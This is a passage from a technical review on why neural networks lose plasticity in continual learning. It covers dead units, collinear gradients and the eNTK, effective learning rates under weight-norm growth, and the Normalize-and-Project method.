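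In *Activation Function Design*, Lillo and Cheney trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 a few classes at a time and varied the slope of the activation function for negative inputs. They counted a unit as dead if it was stuck in a flat region of its activation function or contributed very little to its layer. The share of dead units had a correlation of −0.51 with final accuracy, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, but only −0.11 with the final gradient norm.

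The weak link with gradients is only limited evidence against the idea that dead units do harm by blocking gradients. The gradient norm at the end of training also depends on how well the network has fitted its data, so it is a poor measure of how much gradient gets through. Accuracy in this test also drops when a network forgets earlier classes, so the −0.51 does not reflect plasticity alone. The activation functions also differed, and they could have affected accuracy in ways other than by killing units.

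### Can a dead unit recover?

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, explain why gradient descent does not repair dead units. If a unit's slope is zero on every input, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero for any batch and any labels, so those weights don't change. The proof covers ordinary and stochastic gradient descent. A new task doesn't change this as long as the unit's pre-activations stay in the flat region.

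Joudaki and colleagues' theory distinguishes tanh units from ReLU units, as the scaling argument does. In it, a tanh unit freezes when its incoming weights are very large, and a ReLU unit freezes when its bias is large and negative. A tanh unit is only approximately frozen, because its slope never quite reaches zero. They also argue that learning varied features pushes units towards saturation. This is because a more negative bias in a ReLU unit, or larger weights in a tanh unit, makes the outputs for different inputs less correlated but leaves the unit with almost no slope on most inputs.

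Their experiments fit the theory but do not isolate the cause. They trained four kinds of network on 40 tasks made from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and the share of dead or duplicate units rose as training accuracy fell. Duplicate units are not saturated, but they produce identical outputs and receive identical gradients, so gradient descent never makes them differ.

The theorem assumes that a unit stays saturated on every input, but a unit can leave that state if earlier layers change its inputs. In DQN agents, however, Sokar and colleagues found that units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant.

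Layer normalization offers another way out. When it comes before the activation function, it divides each pre-activation by a quantity that depends on the whole layer, so a dead unit still affects the active ones. Lyle and colleagues work this out for a simpler version that divides the vector of pre-activations $h$ by its length. If $\phi$ is the activation function, $i$ is a dead unit and $j$ an active one, then

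$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{h_j}{\|h\|}\right) = -\phi'\!\left(\frac{h_j}{\|h\|}\right)\frac{h_i h_j}{\|h\|^3},$$

which is not zero. For example, take two ReLU units with pre-activations of 3 and −4. The length is 5, so the first unit outputs 0.6 and the second outputs 0. The derivative of the first unit's output with respect to the second unit's pre-activation is $12/125 = 0.096$. Raising the −4 to −3.9 lifts the first unit's output to about 0.61. Without normalization, changing the second pre-activation would have no effect.

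These gradients are usually much smaller than those of an active unit, so plain gradient descent would move the weights very slowly. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, so the dead unit's weights can take normal-sized steps unless the gradients are so tiny that the small constant in Adam's denominator dominates. These steps may push the unit up or down, depending on which change to the active units would reduce the loss, so the unit may or may not recover.

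Lyle and colleagues illustrated this by simulating a set of pre-activations updated with random gradients for 1,000 steps. Normalization slowed the accumulation of dead units under plain gradient descent, and it kept their number from rising steadily when steps had a fixed length, as in Adam. Nearly all of the benefit came from rescaling the pre-activations rather than subtracting their mean. If normalization comes after the activation function, a dead unit gets no gradient.

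### Sinking pre-activations

Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, separated the effect of the norm from the downward push on pre-activations. They ran most of their tests on networks without normalization layers, trained with Adam on sequences of tasks.

In their explanation, each hidden unit's outgoing weights come to favour the labels of the inputs that activate it as the network learns a task. When the labels change, the resulting errors produce a gradient that pushes the unit's pre-activations down. Averaged over random labels, the downward push from an input with pre-activation $z$ is proportional to $\phi(z)\phi'(z)$, the unit's output times its slope. For ReLU this is never negative, so nothing pushes the unit back up. The ELU activation function outputs negative values for negative inputs, levelling off at −1, so inputs with negative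 pre-activations push the unit back up and the two effects can balance.

As the incoming weights of an ELU unit grow, its pre-activations spread out and the balance point moves further below zero. Weight growth therefore deepens the sinking, though it doesn't start it. The slope of ELU at a negative $z$ is $e^z$, so a pre-activation two standard deviations below zero has a slope of 0.14 if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.00005 if it is 5.

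To test this, they capped the length of each unit's incoming weight vector at its value after the first task. On a sequence of random-label CIFAR-10 tasks, an ELU network with the cap averaged 86.0% accuracy over tasks 31 to 50, measured on each batch before the network trained on it. Without the cap, it averaged 10.1%, no better than guessing. The cap helped with all ten random seeds, but only if it applied to both hidden layers. This is direct evidence that norm growth can destroy plasticity through saturation. The same cap made no difference in a ReLU network whose accuracy had collapsed to 11.3%, as expected from the scaling argument.

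The ReLU network did better when the researchers stopped its pre-activations from sinking. Subtracting the mean from the inputs and from both hidden layers' outputs gave an average accuracy of 98.67% over tasks 31 to 50, but only 62.98% over tasks 181 to 200. When the researchers also restrained the biases, which can push the pre-activations down too, accuracy over tasks 181 to 200 was 99.03%.

The predictions failed on more realistic labels. In a sequence that alternated between five CIFAR-100 classes and one, the cap lowered the ELU network's accuracy by 2.0 points, although Nakatsuka and Kubo had expected it to help. It lowered the ReLU network's accuracy by 3.6 points and did not reduce the share of dead units. Saturation from norm growth thus explains a severe collapse in one kind of network on random labels, but it explains little in the CIFAR-100 sequence, which is harder to interpret.

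They also tested whether the loss of slope slows learning. They took a network that had stopped learning well and gave its second hidden layer the slopes from early in training, without changing the layer's outputs or the network's initial weights. This raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points, depending on the setting. Giving a healthy network the late slopes lowered its accuracy by 6 to 68 points. Changing the learning rate instead did not reproduce the benefit. Because the swap changed only the slopes, it is the best evidence that saturation causes slow learning rather than just accompanying it.

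The swap didn't help everywhere. On permuted MNIST, restoring the early slopes left accuracy on the next task 3.4 points lower, although giving a healthy network the late slopes still harmed it. Saturation may have been only one of several problems by then.

### Plasticity lost without saturation

A network can lose plasticity with few saturated units, as Lyle and colleagues had stressed in a 2023 paper. They trained an 18-layer residual network, which has connections that skip layers, on sequences of image tasks with several activation functions. Some versions used Leaky ReLU or the absolute value, neither of which can produce dead units, and still failed to learn later tasks. Some never did better than guessing. Within a single run, the loss rose and fell with the number of linearised units, and was much less closely linked to the number of dead units in the last hidden layer.

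Linearised units are not a complete explanation either. Lyle and colleagues shifted the inputs of ReLU units in normalized networks by 1 in either direction, which made the units behave more linearly. This often did not hurt performance, and many of the shifted networks still did better than a network without normalization. Lyle and colleagues suggest that normalization helps more by keeping the range of pre-activations stable than by keeping them in a particular range.

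Regression targets with a large mean can also reduce plasticity without saturating units. Lyle and colleagues added a constant to a network's first set of targets. The larger the constant, the worse the network learned new targets, even with layer normalization. Large targets that averaged zero did not have this effect.

Dead units also don't always prevent learning. In a run by Nakatsuka and Kubo on the ImageNet class pairs, 48.6% of the units in the ordinary network's last hidden layer were dead at a learning rate of 0.0001, but the network still learned new tasks better than a fresh one did. On permuted MNIST, a network with capped weights kept its plasticity even though 91.3% of the units in its first hidden layer were dead.

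Normalization did not reliably prevent the loss of plasticity in Nakatsuka and Kubo's experiments. On the ImageNet pairs, a network with layer normalization before its activation functions ended 17.8 points behind a fresh network, although dead units in such a network can receive gradients. Subtracting the mean of each layer's inputs reduced the gap to 1.3 points. On permuted MNIST, the same change left a gap of 8.8 points, and networks with batch normalization fell behind on both sequences. Nakatsuka and Kubo could not explain these remaining losses by sinking pre-activations.

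## Does a growing parameter norm make gradients collinear or sparse?

A network can fail to learn a new task even when gradients reach all of its weights, because the gradients for different inputs may be collinear, meaning that they point along nearly the same line. Each training step then changes the outputs for those inputs together, so the network struggles to tell the inputs apart. Researchers have found collinear gradients in several networks that lost plasticity, but they did not vary the parameter norm alone to test its effect on the gradients. Simple calculations suggest that scaling up all the weights by the same factor does not make gradients more collinear, but growth in one dominant direction can.

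### Over- and under-generalisation

The eNTK predicts how a training step changes a network's outputs. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors, where each error is an output minus its target. If $r$ is the vector of errors, a small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the outputs by roughly

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta K r,$$

where $K$ is the eNTK. The entry $K_{ij}$ sets how much an error on input $j$ moves the output for input $i$.

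In *Disentangling the Causes*, Lyle and colleagues write this matrix as $K = D + G$, where $D$ is diagonal and $G$ describes how the network generalises between inputs. If $G$ is zero, correcting one output leaves the others unchanged, so the network under-generalises and has to memorise each example separately. In the extreme form of over-generalisation, $D$ is zero and every entry of $G$ is the same number, so $K$ has rank 1 and each step moves all the outputs by the same amount. A network that ignored its input and learned a single constant would have such a matrix.

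Suppose two inputs have errors of 1 and −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. If $K$ is the identity matrix, a step changes the outputs by −0.1 and +0.1, so both errors shrink by a tenth. If every entry of $K$ is 1, the two corrections cancel and neither output changes. But if both errors are 1, the network with the all-ones $K$ learns twice as fast as the one with the identity, because each output moves by −0.2 instead of −0.1. An over-generalising network can therefore learn one task quickly and get stuck on the next, if that task requires its outputs to move apart.

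Klein and colleagues link both extremes to plasticity loss, but under-generalisation is the weaker explanation, at least if plasticity loss strictly means lost trainability. When $K$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, all errors shrink at the same rate, which is ideal for memorising random labels, although the network would do badly on unseen examples. Lyle and colleagues likewise consider structure in $G$ desirable but not critical for trainability. A diagonal matrix does slow training if its entries differ widely, since the error on an input whose entry is 0.001 shrinks 1,000 times more slowly than the error on one whose entry is 1.

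The gradient for a single input can also be sparse, with most of its entries zero. Klein and colleagues note that sparse gradients tend to accompany dead units in value-based agents, so sparsity is better understood as a result of saturation than as a separate effect of the norm.

### One large shared feature

The output layer gives the simplest example of collinear gradients. With a single output, the gradient with respect to the output layer's weights is just the vector of features, the activations of the last hidden layer. Suppose two inputs have the features $(B, 1, 0)$ and $(B, 0, 1)$. They share the first feature, and only the other two tell them apart. The output layer's part of the eNTK is

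$$K = \begin{pmatrix} B^2+1 & B^2 \\ B^2 & B^2+1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the cosine between the two gradients is $B^2/(B^2+1)$. The eigenvalues are $2B^2+1$, for moving both outputs together, and 1, for moving them apart. The table shows what happens as $B$ grows, with a learning rate of 1 divided by the larger eigenvalue.

| Shared feature $B$ | Cosine between gradients | Ratio of eigenvalues | Steps to shrink the difference in errors 1,000-fold |
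|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 201 | 1,385 |

The large shared feature forces a small learning rate, so the network needs many steps to separate the two inputs. This is the same problem as a sharp loss surface with few useful directions. Under squared error, the eNTK and the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian have the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor. Prakash and colleagues prove a version of this result for other losses, with the eNTK weighted by the second derivative of the loss. Collinear gradients therefore partly overlap with the survey's first mechanism.

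Larger features alone do not make the gradients more collinear. If all the features for $B = 1$ are made ten times as large, the vectors become $(10, 10, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 10)$, but the cosine is still 0.5 and the ratio is still 3. The same holds for a ReLU network without biases or normalization layers, because multiplying every weight by the same number scales all its output gradients equally.

When the parameter norm of a scale-invariant layer grows, the layer's gradients shrink by the same factor for every input, so the angles between them stay the same. But a network's eNTK is the sum of one matrix per layer, and uneven growth across layers gives some of them more influence on the sum. If those layers have more collinear gradients than the rest, the network's gradients become more collinear overall.

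Normalization does not remove a large shared feature. Applying layer normalization to the two feature vectors with $B = 10$ lowers the cosine only from 0.99 to 0.98 and the eigenvalue ratio from 201 to 120.

### Gradients in networks that lost plasticity

The survey cites a set of heat maps as its evidence for this mechanism. Lyle and colleagues computed the eNTK on batches of 64 inputs for the three networks described earlier, which had lost plasticity after training on large-mean targets, memorising random labels with ReLU, and memorising random labels with Leaky ReLU. They compared each with a randomly initialised network. In the networks that had lost plasticity, the cosines between gradients were larger and gradient lengths varied more across inputs.

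The network trained on large-mean targets had an eNTK close to the sum of a diagonal matrix and a rank-1 matrix. The ReLU network, which had many dead units, had a block-diagonal eNTK, so an error on one input affected other inputs in its group but few outside it. In all three networks, the off-diagonal entries were close to a low-rank matrix.

These results show that different kinds of training can lead to similar gradient problems. They provide little evidence about the norm's effect, because Lyle and colleagues did not compare networks that differed only in the size of their weights. The large-mean network had also trained for only a few hundred steps, which leaves little time for the gradual norm growth that occurs over millions of steps.

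### Targets with a large mean

Lyle and colleagues studied the large-mean case in more detail because it resembles value-based reinforcement learning, where raising the discount factor raises the targets. Raising it also makes an agent rely more on its own estimates, so they ran the experiment without reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of target size.

They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to predict $\sin(10^5 f(x)) + b$, where $f$ is a randomly initialised network and $b$ is 0, 8, 16 or 32. They then trained it on new random targets, either with the same $b$ or with $b = 0$. In both cases, a larger $b$ in the first round of training harmed later learning.

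To find out why, they computed the singular values of a matrix containing the last hidden layer's features for 128 images. These values measure how large the features are along different directions. Without layer normalization, the largest singular value was around $10^3$ after training on targets with a mean of zero and around $10^8$ when the mean was 100. The features' component along the corresponding direction was nearly constant across images and supplied most of the output's mean, so it played the same role as the feature $B$ in the example above.

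The network could have produced the mean by raising its output layer's bias, without affecting the features. But the size of that bias showed no consistent trend as the target mean grew. Adam's step size may explain why. With a learning rate of 0.001, a typical step raises the output by at most about 0.001 through the bias. If the last hidden layer has 256 units with activations of 1, raising each outgoing weight by 0.001 raises the output by 0.256, so the network reaches a large mean much sooner through its features.

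The large singular value remained after the network trained on new targets. When those targets averaged zero, its direction contributed almost nothing to the output but still made the features badly conditioned. Layer normalization capped the largest singular value, but the smaller ones still shrank relative to it.

Large targets alone did not harm later learning when Lyle and colleagues scaled up a smooth, zero-mean part of the first targets. The loss on new targets rose only when the new targets were larger, and only by the amount expected from squared error on larger numbers.

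This contrast is evidence against the idea that norm growth alone makes gradients collinear. A network without normalization layers usually needs larger weights to produce larger outputs, whatever their mean, but only a large mean did lasting damage. The comparison is indirect because Lyle and colleagues did not match the parameter norms of the two kinds of network. The large mean probably causes both norm growth and collinear gradients, because building a huge constant feature enlarges some weights and aligns the gradients.

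Lyle and colleagues found support for the role of the mean by changing how the network represents its targets. A DQN agent with a discount factor of 0.99 lost plasticity when trained with a regression loss, even with layer normalization. They then replaced regression with classification over a grid of possible values, splitting each target's probability between the two nearest grid points. The agent kept its plasticity, apparently because it could now represent a large value without a large constant feature.

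### The rank limit in linearised networks

Linearised units offer a route to collinear gradients that does not depend on the norm at all. If every unit in a network without biases is linearised, the network behaves locally like a product of matrices applied to the input. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights of layer $k$ is then a linear function of the input, $A_k x$ for some matrix $A_k$. With the inputs as the columns of $X$, the eNTK is

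$$K = X^\top \left(\sum_k A_k^\top A_k\right) X,$$

so its rank cannot exceed the rank of $X$.

For a network whose input is a single number, such as $f(x) = abx$, the gradient with respect to $(a, b)$ is $(bx, ax)$. This lies along the same line for every $x$, so the eNTK has rank 1 however many inputs there are. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the eNTK of a fully linearised network has rank at most 3,072. On 10,000 images, the network therefore cannot adjust all its outputs independently.

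In a batch of 64 photographs, the rank can't exceed 64 anyway, so this limit adds no constraint and cannot explain the heat maps by itself. Lyle and colleagues point out that dead units can reduce the rank further by removing directions from the matrices $A_k$. But multiplying the weights by a constant does not change the rank of any of these matrices, so a larger norm does not tighten the limit.

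### Gradients in Atari agents

Lyle and colleagues (2023) looked at gradients of the loss rather than of the output. For a network with one output and squared error, the loss gradient for an input is its error times its output gradient. If the output gradients for two inputs are collinear and point the same way, their loss gradients have a cosine near 1 when the errors have the same sign and near −1 when the signs differ.

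They computed matrices of these cosines for the Atari agents mentioned earlier, which they trained with double DQN. In games where layer normalization greatly improved the score, it also made the gradients less correlated. But the overall tendency was slight, and the matrices varied a lot between games, networks and random seeds.

The pattern was clearest in Freeway, a game where agents tend to either reach the maximum score or learn nothing. All the agents that made progress had matrices with most of their weight on the diagonal, while those that never improved kept the degenerate structure they started with. Lyle and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the degeneracy causes poor performance or results from it.

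The timing also fits poorly with norm growth as the cause. In several games, gradients were highly collinear early in training and became more independent later, even though weights usually grow during training. The agents that failed on Freeway never started learning, so they had not lost an earlier ability to learn.

Their random-walk experiment, described earlier, tests the effect of the norm more directly. The copy that moved in random directions should also have gained norm, but only the trained copy developed gradients that pointed in opposing directions. So moving the weights away from their initial values is probably not enough to cause this interference, although the experiment did not match the norms of the two copies.

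### From the norm to the spectral norm

The missing argument for how norm growth could make gradients collinear comes from Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*. They focus on the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. The squared parameter norm of a layer is the sum of its squared singular values, so

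$$\|W\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{rank}(W)}\;\sigma_1(W),$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the spectral norm. If the parameter norm keeps growing, the spectral norm eventually has to grow too. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that this can reduce gradient diversity, by which they mean how widely the loss gradients for different examples spread across directions.

For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights is $\delta h^\top$, where $h$ is the vector of inputs to the layer and $\delta$ is the error signal that comes back from the layers above. The cosine between two examples' gradients is the cosine between their error signals times the cosine between their layer inputs. The error signal passes back through the next layer's weights, so those weights can align the signals of different examples.

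Parameter norm growth aligns gradients only if it favours some directions over others. For example, a diagonal weight matrix with entries $s$ and 1 maps the orthogonal error signals $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(s, 1)$ and $(s, -1)$. Their cosine is 0 for $s = 1$, 0.8 for $s = 3$ and 0.98 for $s = 10$. The matrix with entries 10 and 1 has a parameter norm of about 10. A diagonal matrix with both entries equal to 7.1 has the same norm but leaves the signals orthogonal.

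Lewandowski and colleagues found that the largest singular values in their networks grew, while the smallest stayed roughly constant in every architecture they tried. This uneven growth connects a growing norm to collinear gradients, since the inequality alone allows all the singular values to grow together.

They also derive a limit on rank. In a layer with $d$ units, the gradients for a set of examples span at most $d$ times as many dimensions as the rank of the next layer's weight matrix. This limit is loose: with 256 units, it allows the gradients to span 256 dimensions even if the next layer's matrix has rank 1. The error signals are then all collinear, but the gradients can still point in different directions because the layer's inputs can differ. Gradients in a layer are strongly collinear only if both the error signals and the inputs align.

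The experimental evidence comes from 18-layer residual networks with batch normalization, trained to memorise successive sets of random labels for images from three datasets. As the ordinary networks lost trainability, their average spectral norm rose. A penalty that holds each layer's largest singular value near 1 helped preserve trainability. But the penalty also limits the parameter norm and could reduce sharpness, so the result does not show that collinear gradients caused the loss of trainability.

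Lewandowski and colleagues give one example in which the weights change size and the function stays fixed. It is a network with two hidden ReLU units and no biases, whose hidden and output weights are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & c \\ 1/c & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1/c & c \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the inputs $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, the output is 1 for any positive $c$, but the spectral norm of $W_1$ is $c + 1/c$. When the targets changed, networks with a smaller spectral norm learned more reliably across a range of step sizes.

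In this example, however, each input activates a different hidden unit, so the two output gradients are orthogonal for every $c$, not collinear. The eNTK is $c^2 + 1/c^2$ times the identity matrix, a factor of 2 at $c = 1$ and about 100 at $c = 10$. The larger weights only narrow the range of safe learning rates, which is the sharpness mechanism.

Weights that are too small can also cause an imbalance. In another of their examples, a network fits its first task with some weights close to zero, and the next task needs those weights. The gradient for the new input is proportional to the small weights, so learning starts very slowly. The weight matrix is badly conditioned even though its norm has not grown.

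### Churn and the rank of the eNTK

More recent work on reinforcement learning examines the effects of collinear gradients. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) study churn, the change that training on one batch causes in a network's outputs on data outside the batch. For a small step, this change is the dot product of the step with the output gradient for the outside input. The off-diagonal entries of the eNTK therefore determine churn under plain gradient descent. In the example with a shared feature, a step meant to correct only the first output moves the second half as far when $B = 1$ and 99% as far when $B = 10$.

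Tang and colleagues found that as agents learned one task after another, the rank of the eNTK gradually fell and churn got worse. Adding a term to the training loss that discourages churn helped prevent the rank from collapsing. Agents trained with this term also did better than agents trained with related methods in most of 24 continual-learning environments.

This is stronger evidence of harm from correlated gradients than the heat maps are, because the method acts on the gradients directly. But Tang and colleagues show that their method also adjusts the size of the training steps, so the gain may not come entirely from less correlated gradients. They did not set out to test whether norm growth caused the rank to fall. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) lists unconstrained norm growth as an early sign of a falling eNTK rank, but it does so in a classification of existing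 remedies, which doesn't test whether norm growth is the cause.

Other papers propose remedies based on the same explanation. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* attributes plasticity loss to churn and a collapsing eNTK rank, and proposes layers that mix a fixed pathway with a learned one. *SPHERE* applies the theory to mixture-of-experts networks, which divide the work among several subnetworks.

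The rank of the eNTK can fall without a change in the network, because the eNTK also depends on the inputs. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the rank in ten continual settings. In a grid world that alternated between small and large rooms, the rank rose and fell with room size for every method, because random exploration of the larger room produced fewer distinct views. On a simulated running robot, the rank depended mostly on the task, because large shifts in the observations saturated the network's tanh units.

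The same experiments tested neuroevolution methods, which search for good weights by trying random variations. None of these methods lost eNTK rank. Like the random-walk result, this suggests that how gradient-based training moves the weights matters more than the fact that they move.

The rank is also an imperfect predictor of whether a network can learn. When Wang and colleagues tested warning signs on very small regression networks, the rank correctly predicted the better learner about 77% of the time, more often than the share of active units but less often than their gradient-based measure.

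Their proof explains part of the gap. They constructed a network that cannot learn one particular set of labels, even though its eNTK can be close to full rank. With 100 inputs, their rank measure is 98 out of a possible 99, yet gradient descent makes no progress at any learning rate.

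## Does a growing parameter norm raise or lower the effective learning rate?

In a network with normalization layers, a growing parameter norm lowers the effective learning rate because each training step turns the weights through a smaller angle. In a network without them, the gradients grow with the weights, and a step of plain gradient descent usually has a larger effect. Klein and colleagues describe only networks without normalization, although their source, *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* by Lyle and colleagues, is mostly about networks with it.

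### Why normalization reverses the effect

If a function $f$ is scale-invariant, then $f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$ for every positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla f(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(\theta),$$

so weights that are five times as long have gradients five times as short. For example, the output $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is 0.6 both at the weights (3, 4) and at (15, 20). Raising $a$ by 0.1 lifts the output by about 0.013 in the first case and by only 0.003 in the second.

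To see what this does to training, write the weights as $\theta = c\tilde\theta$, where $\tilde\theta$ has length 1 and $c$ is the parameter norm. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta - \eta\nabla f(\theta) = c\left(\tilde\theta - \frac{\eta}{c^2}\nabla f(\tilde\theta)\right).$$

The factor $c$ outside the brackets has no effect on the output. The step therefore does exactly what a learning rate of $\eta/c^2$ would do to weights of length 1. If the optimizer instead takes a step of fixed length $\eta$ in some direction $u$, the result is $c\,(\tilde\theta - \frac{\eta}{c}u)$, which is equivalent to a learning rate of $\eta/c$. The effective learning rate is therefore

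$$\tilde\eta = \begin{cases} \eta/\|\theta\|^2 & \text{for plain gradient steps,} \\ \eta/\|\theta\| & \text{for steps of fixed length.} \end{cases}$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter norm of 10 gives an effective rate of 0.0001 for plain gradient steps and 0.001 for steps of fixed length. If the norm grows to 50, the first rate falls 25-fold to 0.000004 and the second falls fivefold to 0.0002.

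In a normalized network, weight growth lowers the effective learning rate of plain gradient descent in two ways. The gradient gets shorter, and a step of any given length turns the longer weight vector less. Adam's steps have a roughly fixed length, so only the second effect applies to it. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) accordingly found that Adam only partly removes the influence of normalization on the learning rate. It also showed that an L2 penalty has no regularizing effect on a normalized network, but changes the effective learning rate by changing the size of the weights.

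### Without normalization layers

In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases or normalization layers, multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ and its gradient with respect to the weights by $c^{L-1}$. The table compares the effect of one small step on such a network with four layers and on a fully scale-invariant network, after all the weights have grown fivefold, assuming that the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs stays the same.

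| Network | Kind of step | Turn in the weights' direction | Change in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | Plain gradient | 25 times smaller | 25 times smaller |
| Scale-invariant | Fixed length | 5 times smaller | 5 times smaller |
| Four-layer ReLU, no normalization | Plain gradient | 25 times larger | 15,625 times larger |
| Four-layer ReLU, no normalization | Fixed length | 5 times smaller | 125 times larger |

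The survey's account matches the third row, where longer weights produce longer gradients and training can become unstable. The last row, which is closest to Adam, is harder to classify. The outputs move 125 times as far per step, which can wreck a regression network whose targets have stayed the same size. But the outputs are also 625 times as large, so relative to their size they change one-fifth as fast. The decisions of a classifier of this kind depend only on the direction of its weights, so it needs about five times as many steps to reverse a wrong one. Growing weights can therefore slow learning by lowering the effective learning rate, even without normalization layers. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) similarly argues that weight decay raises the effective learning rate in networks that are not scale-invariant.

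### Restoring the norm after every task

Lyle and colleagues showed both patterns by training a small convolutional network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images, redrawing the labels 500 times. In the network without normalization layers, the parameter norm grew rapidly and the output gradient norm rose to unstable values. In an otherwise identical network with layer normalization, the parameter norm also grew, but the output gradients shrank sharply. Both networks got worse at later tasks.

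They then trained the normalized network again and, after every task, rescaled its weights to their norm at initialization. Rescaling changed neither the directions of the weights nor the network's outputs. With this one addition, the network still learned new labels as well as a freshly initialized one after hundreds of tasks.

The rescaling changed the length of the weights but not the function they computed, so the length must have been causing the harm, which correlations between the norm and plasticity could not establish. The result also helps to separate the four mechanisms. In a scale-invariant network, shrinking the weights does not revive dead units or change the angles between gradients within each layer, and it makes the loss landscape sharper, as earlier sections explain. Since the network still recovered, the remaining explanation is the effective learning rate, perhaps together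 with the balance between layers, which the rescaling also restored.

The result applies to one small network with layer normalization on an artificial task. Lyle and colleagues do not report the same test on the network without normalization layers, where rescaling would have changed the outputs.

### Twin networks

If norm growth in a normalized network is just a hidden learning-rate schedule, an explicit schedule should be able to reproduce its effect. To test this, Lyle and colleagues trained pairs of convolutional networks with layer normalization on CIFAR-10 with its ordinary labels. Both networks in a pair used Adam, started from the same weights, and saw the same data in the same order. They let the weight norms change freely in one network and rescaled each layer of the other to a constant norm after every step.

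They compared three ways of setting the constant-norm twin's learning rate. When they adjusted it separately for each layer to match the free twin's effective learning rate, the two networks followed the same course. For example, if a layer's norm had doubled in the free twin, the matching layer in the constant-norm twin trained at half the original rate. A single adjustment for the whole network, based on the ratio of the twins' norms, left a very small gap between them. With no adjustment, the gap was larger but still modest.

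The algebra guarantees the layer-by-layer match. The more useful finding is that one global schedule came so close, even though layers grow at different rates and a single number cannot track them all. On this short, unchanging task, however, the effective learning rate made little difference to the learning curves either way. The experiment therefore shows how norm growth can be translated into a schedule, but gives little evidence about how much harm that growth does.

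### Normalize-and-Project

Lyle and colleagues turned these findings into a training method, Normalize-and-Project (NaP). Before training, one inserts a layer normalization before every nonlinear function that does not already have one. After an optimizer step, one rescales each layer's weight matrix $W_l$ to its initial norm $\rho_l$:

$$W_l \leftarrow \rho_l\,\frac{W_l}{\|W_l\|}.$$

Suppose a layer has the weights (3, 4), with a norm of 5, and a perpendicular step moves them to (2.2, 4.6). The norm is now about 5.1, so the projection multiplies both weights by 0.98, giving (2.16, 4.51). This removes the added length but keeps the change in direction. The projection could undo a step completely only if the step pointed along the weights, and gradients in a scale-invariant layer never do. Because the norm stays fixed, the effective learning rate equals the learning rate the experimenter sets,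 up to a constant for each layer.

In agents trained with Rainbow, projecting every 1,000 steps gave nearly the same results as projecting every step. Normalization layers often have learnable scales and offsets, which can also drift. Lyle and colleagues suggest either rescaling these parameters together or pulling them gently back to their starting values. They found that this drift caused no trouble in most short runs on unchanging data, but was a concern in reinforcement learning and in long sequences of tasks.

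The NaP experiments used 200 successive relabelings of CIFAR-10, over 20 million optimizer steps at a constant learning rate, in a small convolutional network and a fully connected one. They also tested six existing remedies with and without NaP, including ReDo, shrink-and-perturb, an L2 penalty and a penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values. Adding NaP improved nearly all of the remedies and removed most of the wide differences in how well they worked. In the fully connected network, the curves with NaP were almost indistinguishable. ReDo was the exception, perhaps because its way of resetting units was designed for networks without normalization.

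Because NaP adds normalization layers as well as fixing the norm, these gains over ordinary networks cannot all come from the effective learning rate. In a more specific experiment, transformers memorised 1,024 random strings of 512 characters, which were replaced with new ones every 1,000 steps. Unregularized networks lost plasticity. Weight projection and weight decay both helped, and projection behaved much like strong weight decay. Letting the normalization layers' scales grow freely slowed learning somewhat.

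On data that do not change, NaP did little harm and sometimes helped. Lyle and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network and with one that had the extra normalization layers but no projection. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, on test images in the first two rows and on text tokens in the others.

| Benchmark | Ordinary network | Extra normalization only | NaP |
|---|---|---|---|
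| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 94.47 | 94.64 |
| ImageNet | 77.08 | 77.45 | 77.26 |
| C4 web text | 44.8 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| LAMBADA passages | 54.1 | 53.6 | 56.6 |

The two text results come from a 400-million-parameter transformer trained on C4. The extra normalization layers alone did not improve its performance, so its small gains came from the projection.

In the most realistic test of plasticity, a Rainbow agent played ten Atari games in sequence for 20 million frames each and then went through all ten again, for a total of 400 million frames. The experimenters kept the network's weights throughout but reset the optimizer and restarted the learning-rate schedule at every new game. Ordinary Rainbow did badly on the second round, with or without layer normalization, while the agent with NaP learned about as well as a freshly initialised network. Because the schedule restarted for every agent, the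 ordinary agents' trouble did not come from a learning rate that was still low from the previous game. With layer normalization but no projection, restarting the schedule resets $\eta$ but not the parameter norm, so the effective rate would still start each game lower than the last.

### Agents that needed the decay

When trained on a single game, Rainbow with a constant effective learning rate often scored below a layer-normalized agent whose weights could grow, and on some games it made no progress. This is surprising because an agent's data and targets change as it learns, and agents of this type usually train at a constant nominal learning rate. The growing norm had been lowering the effective rate, and the agents' performance depended on that decline.

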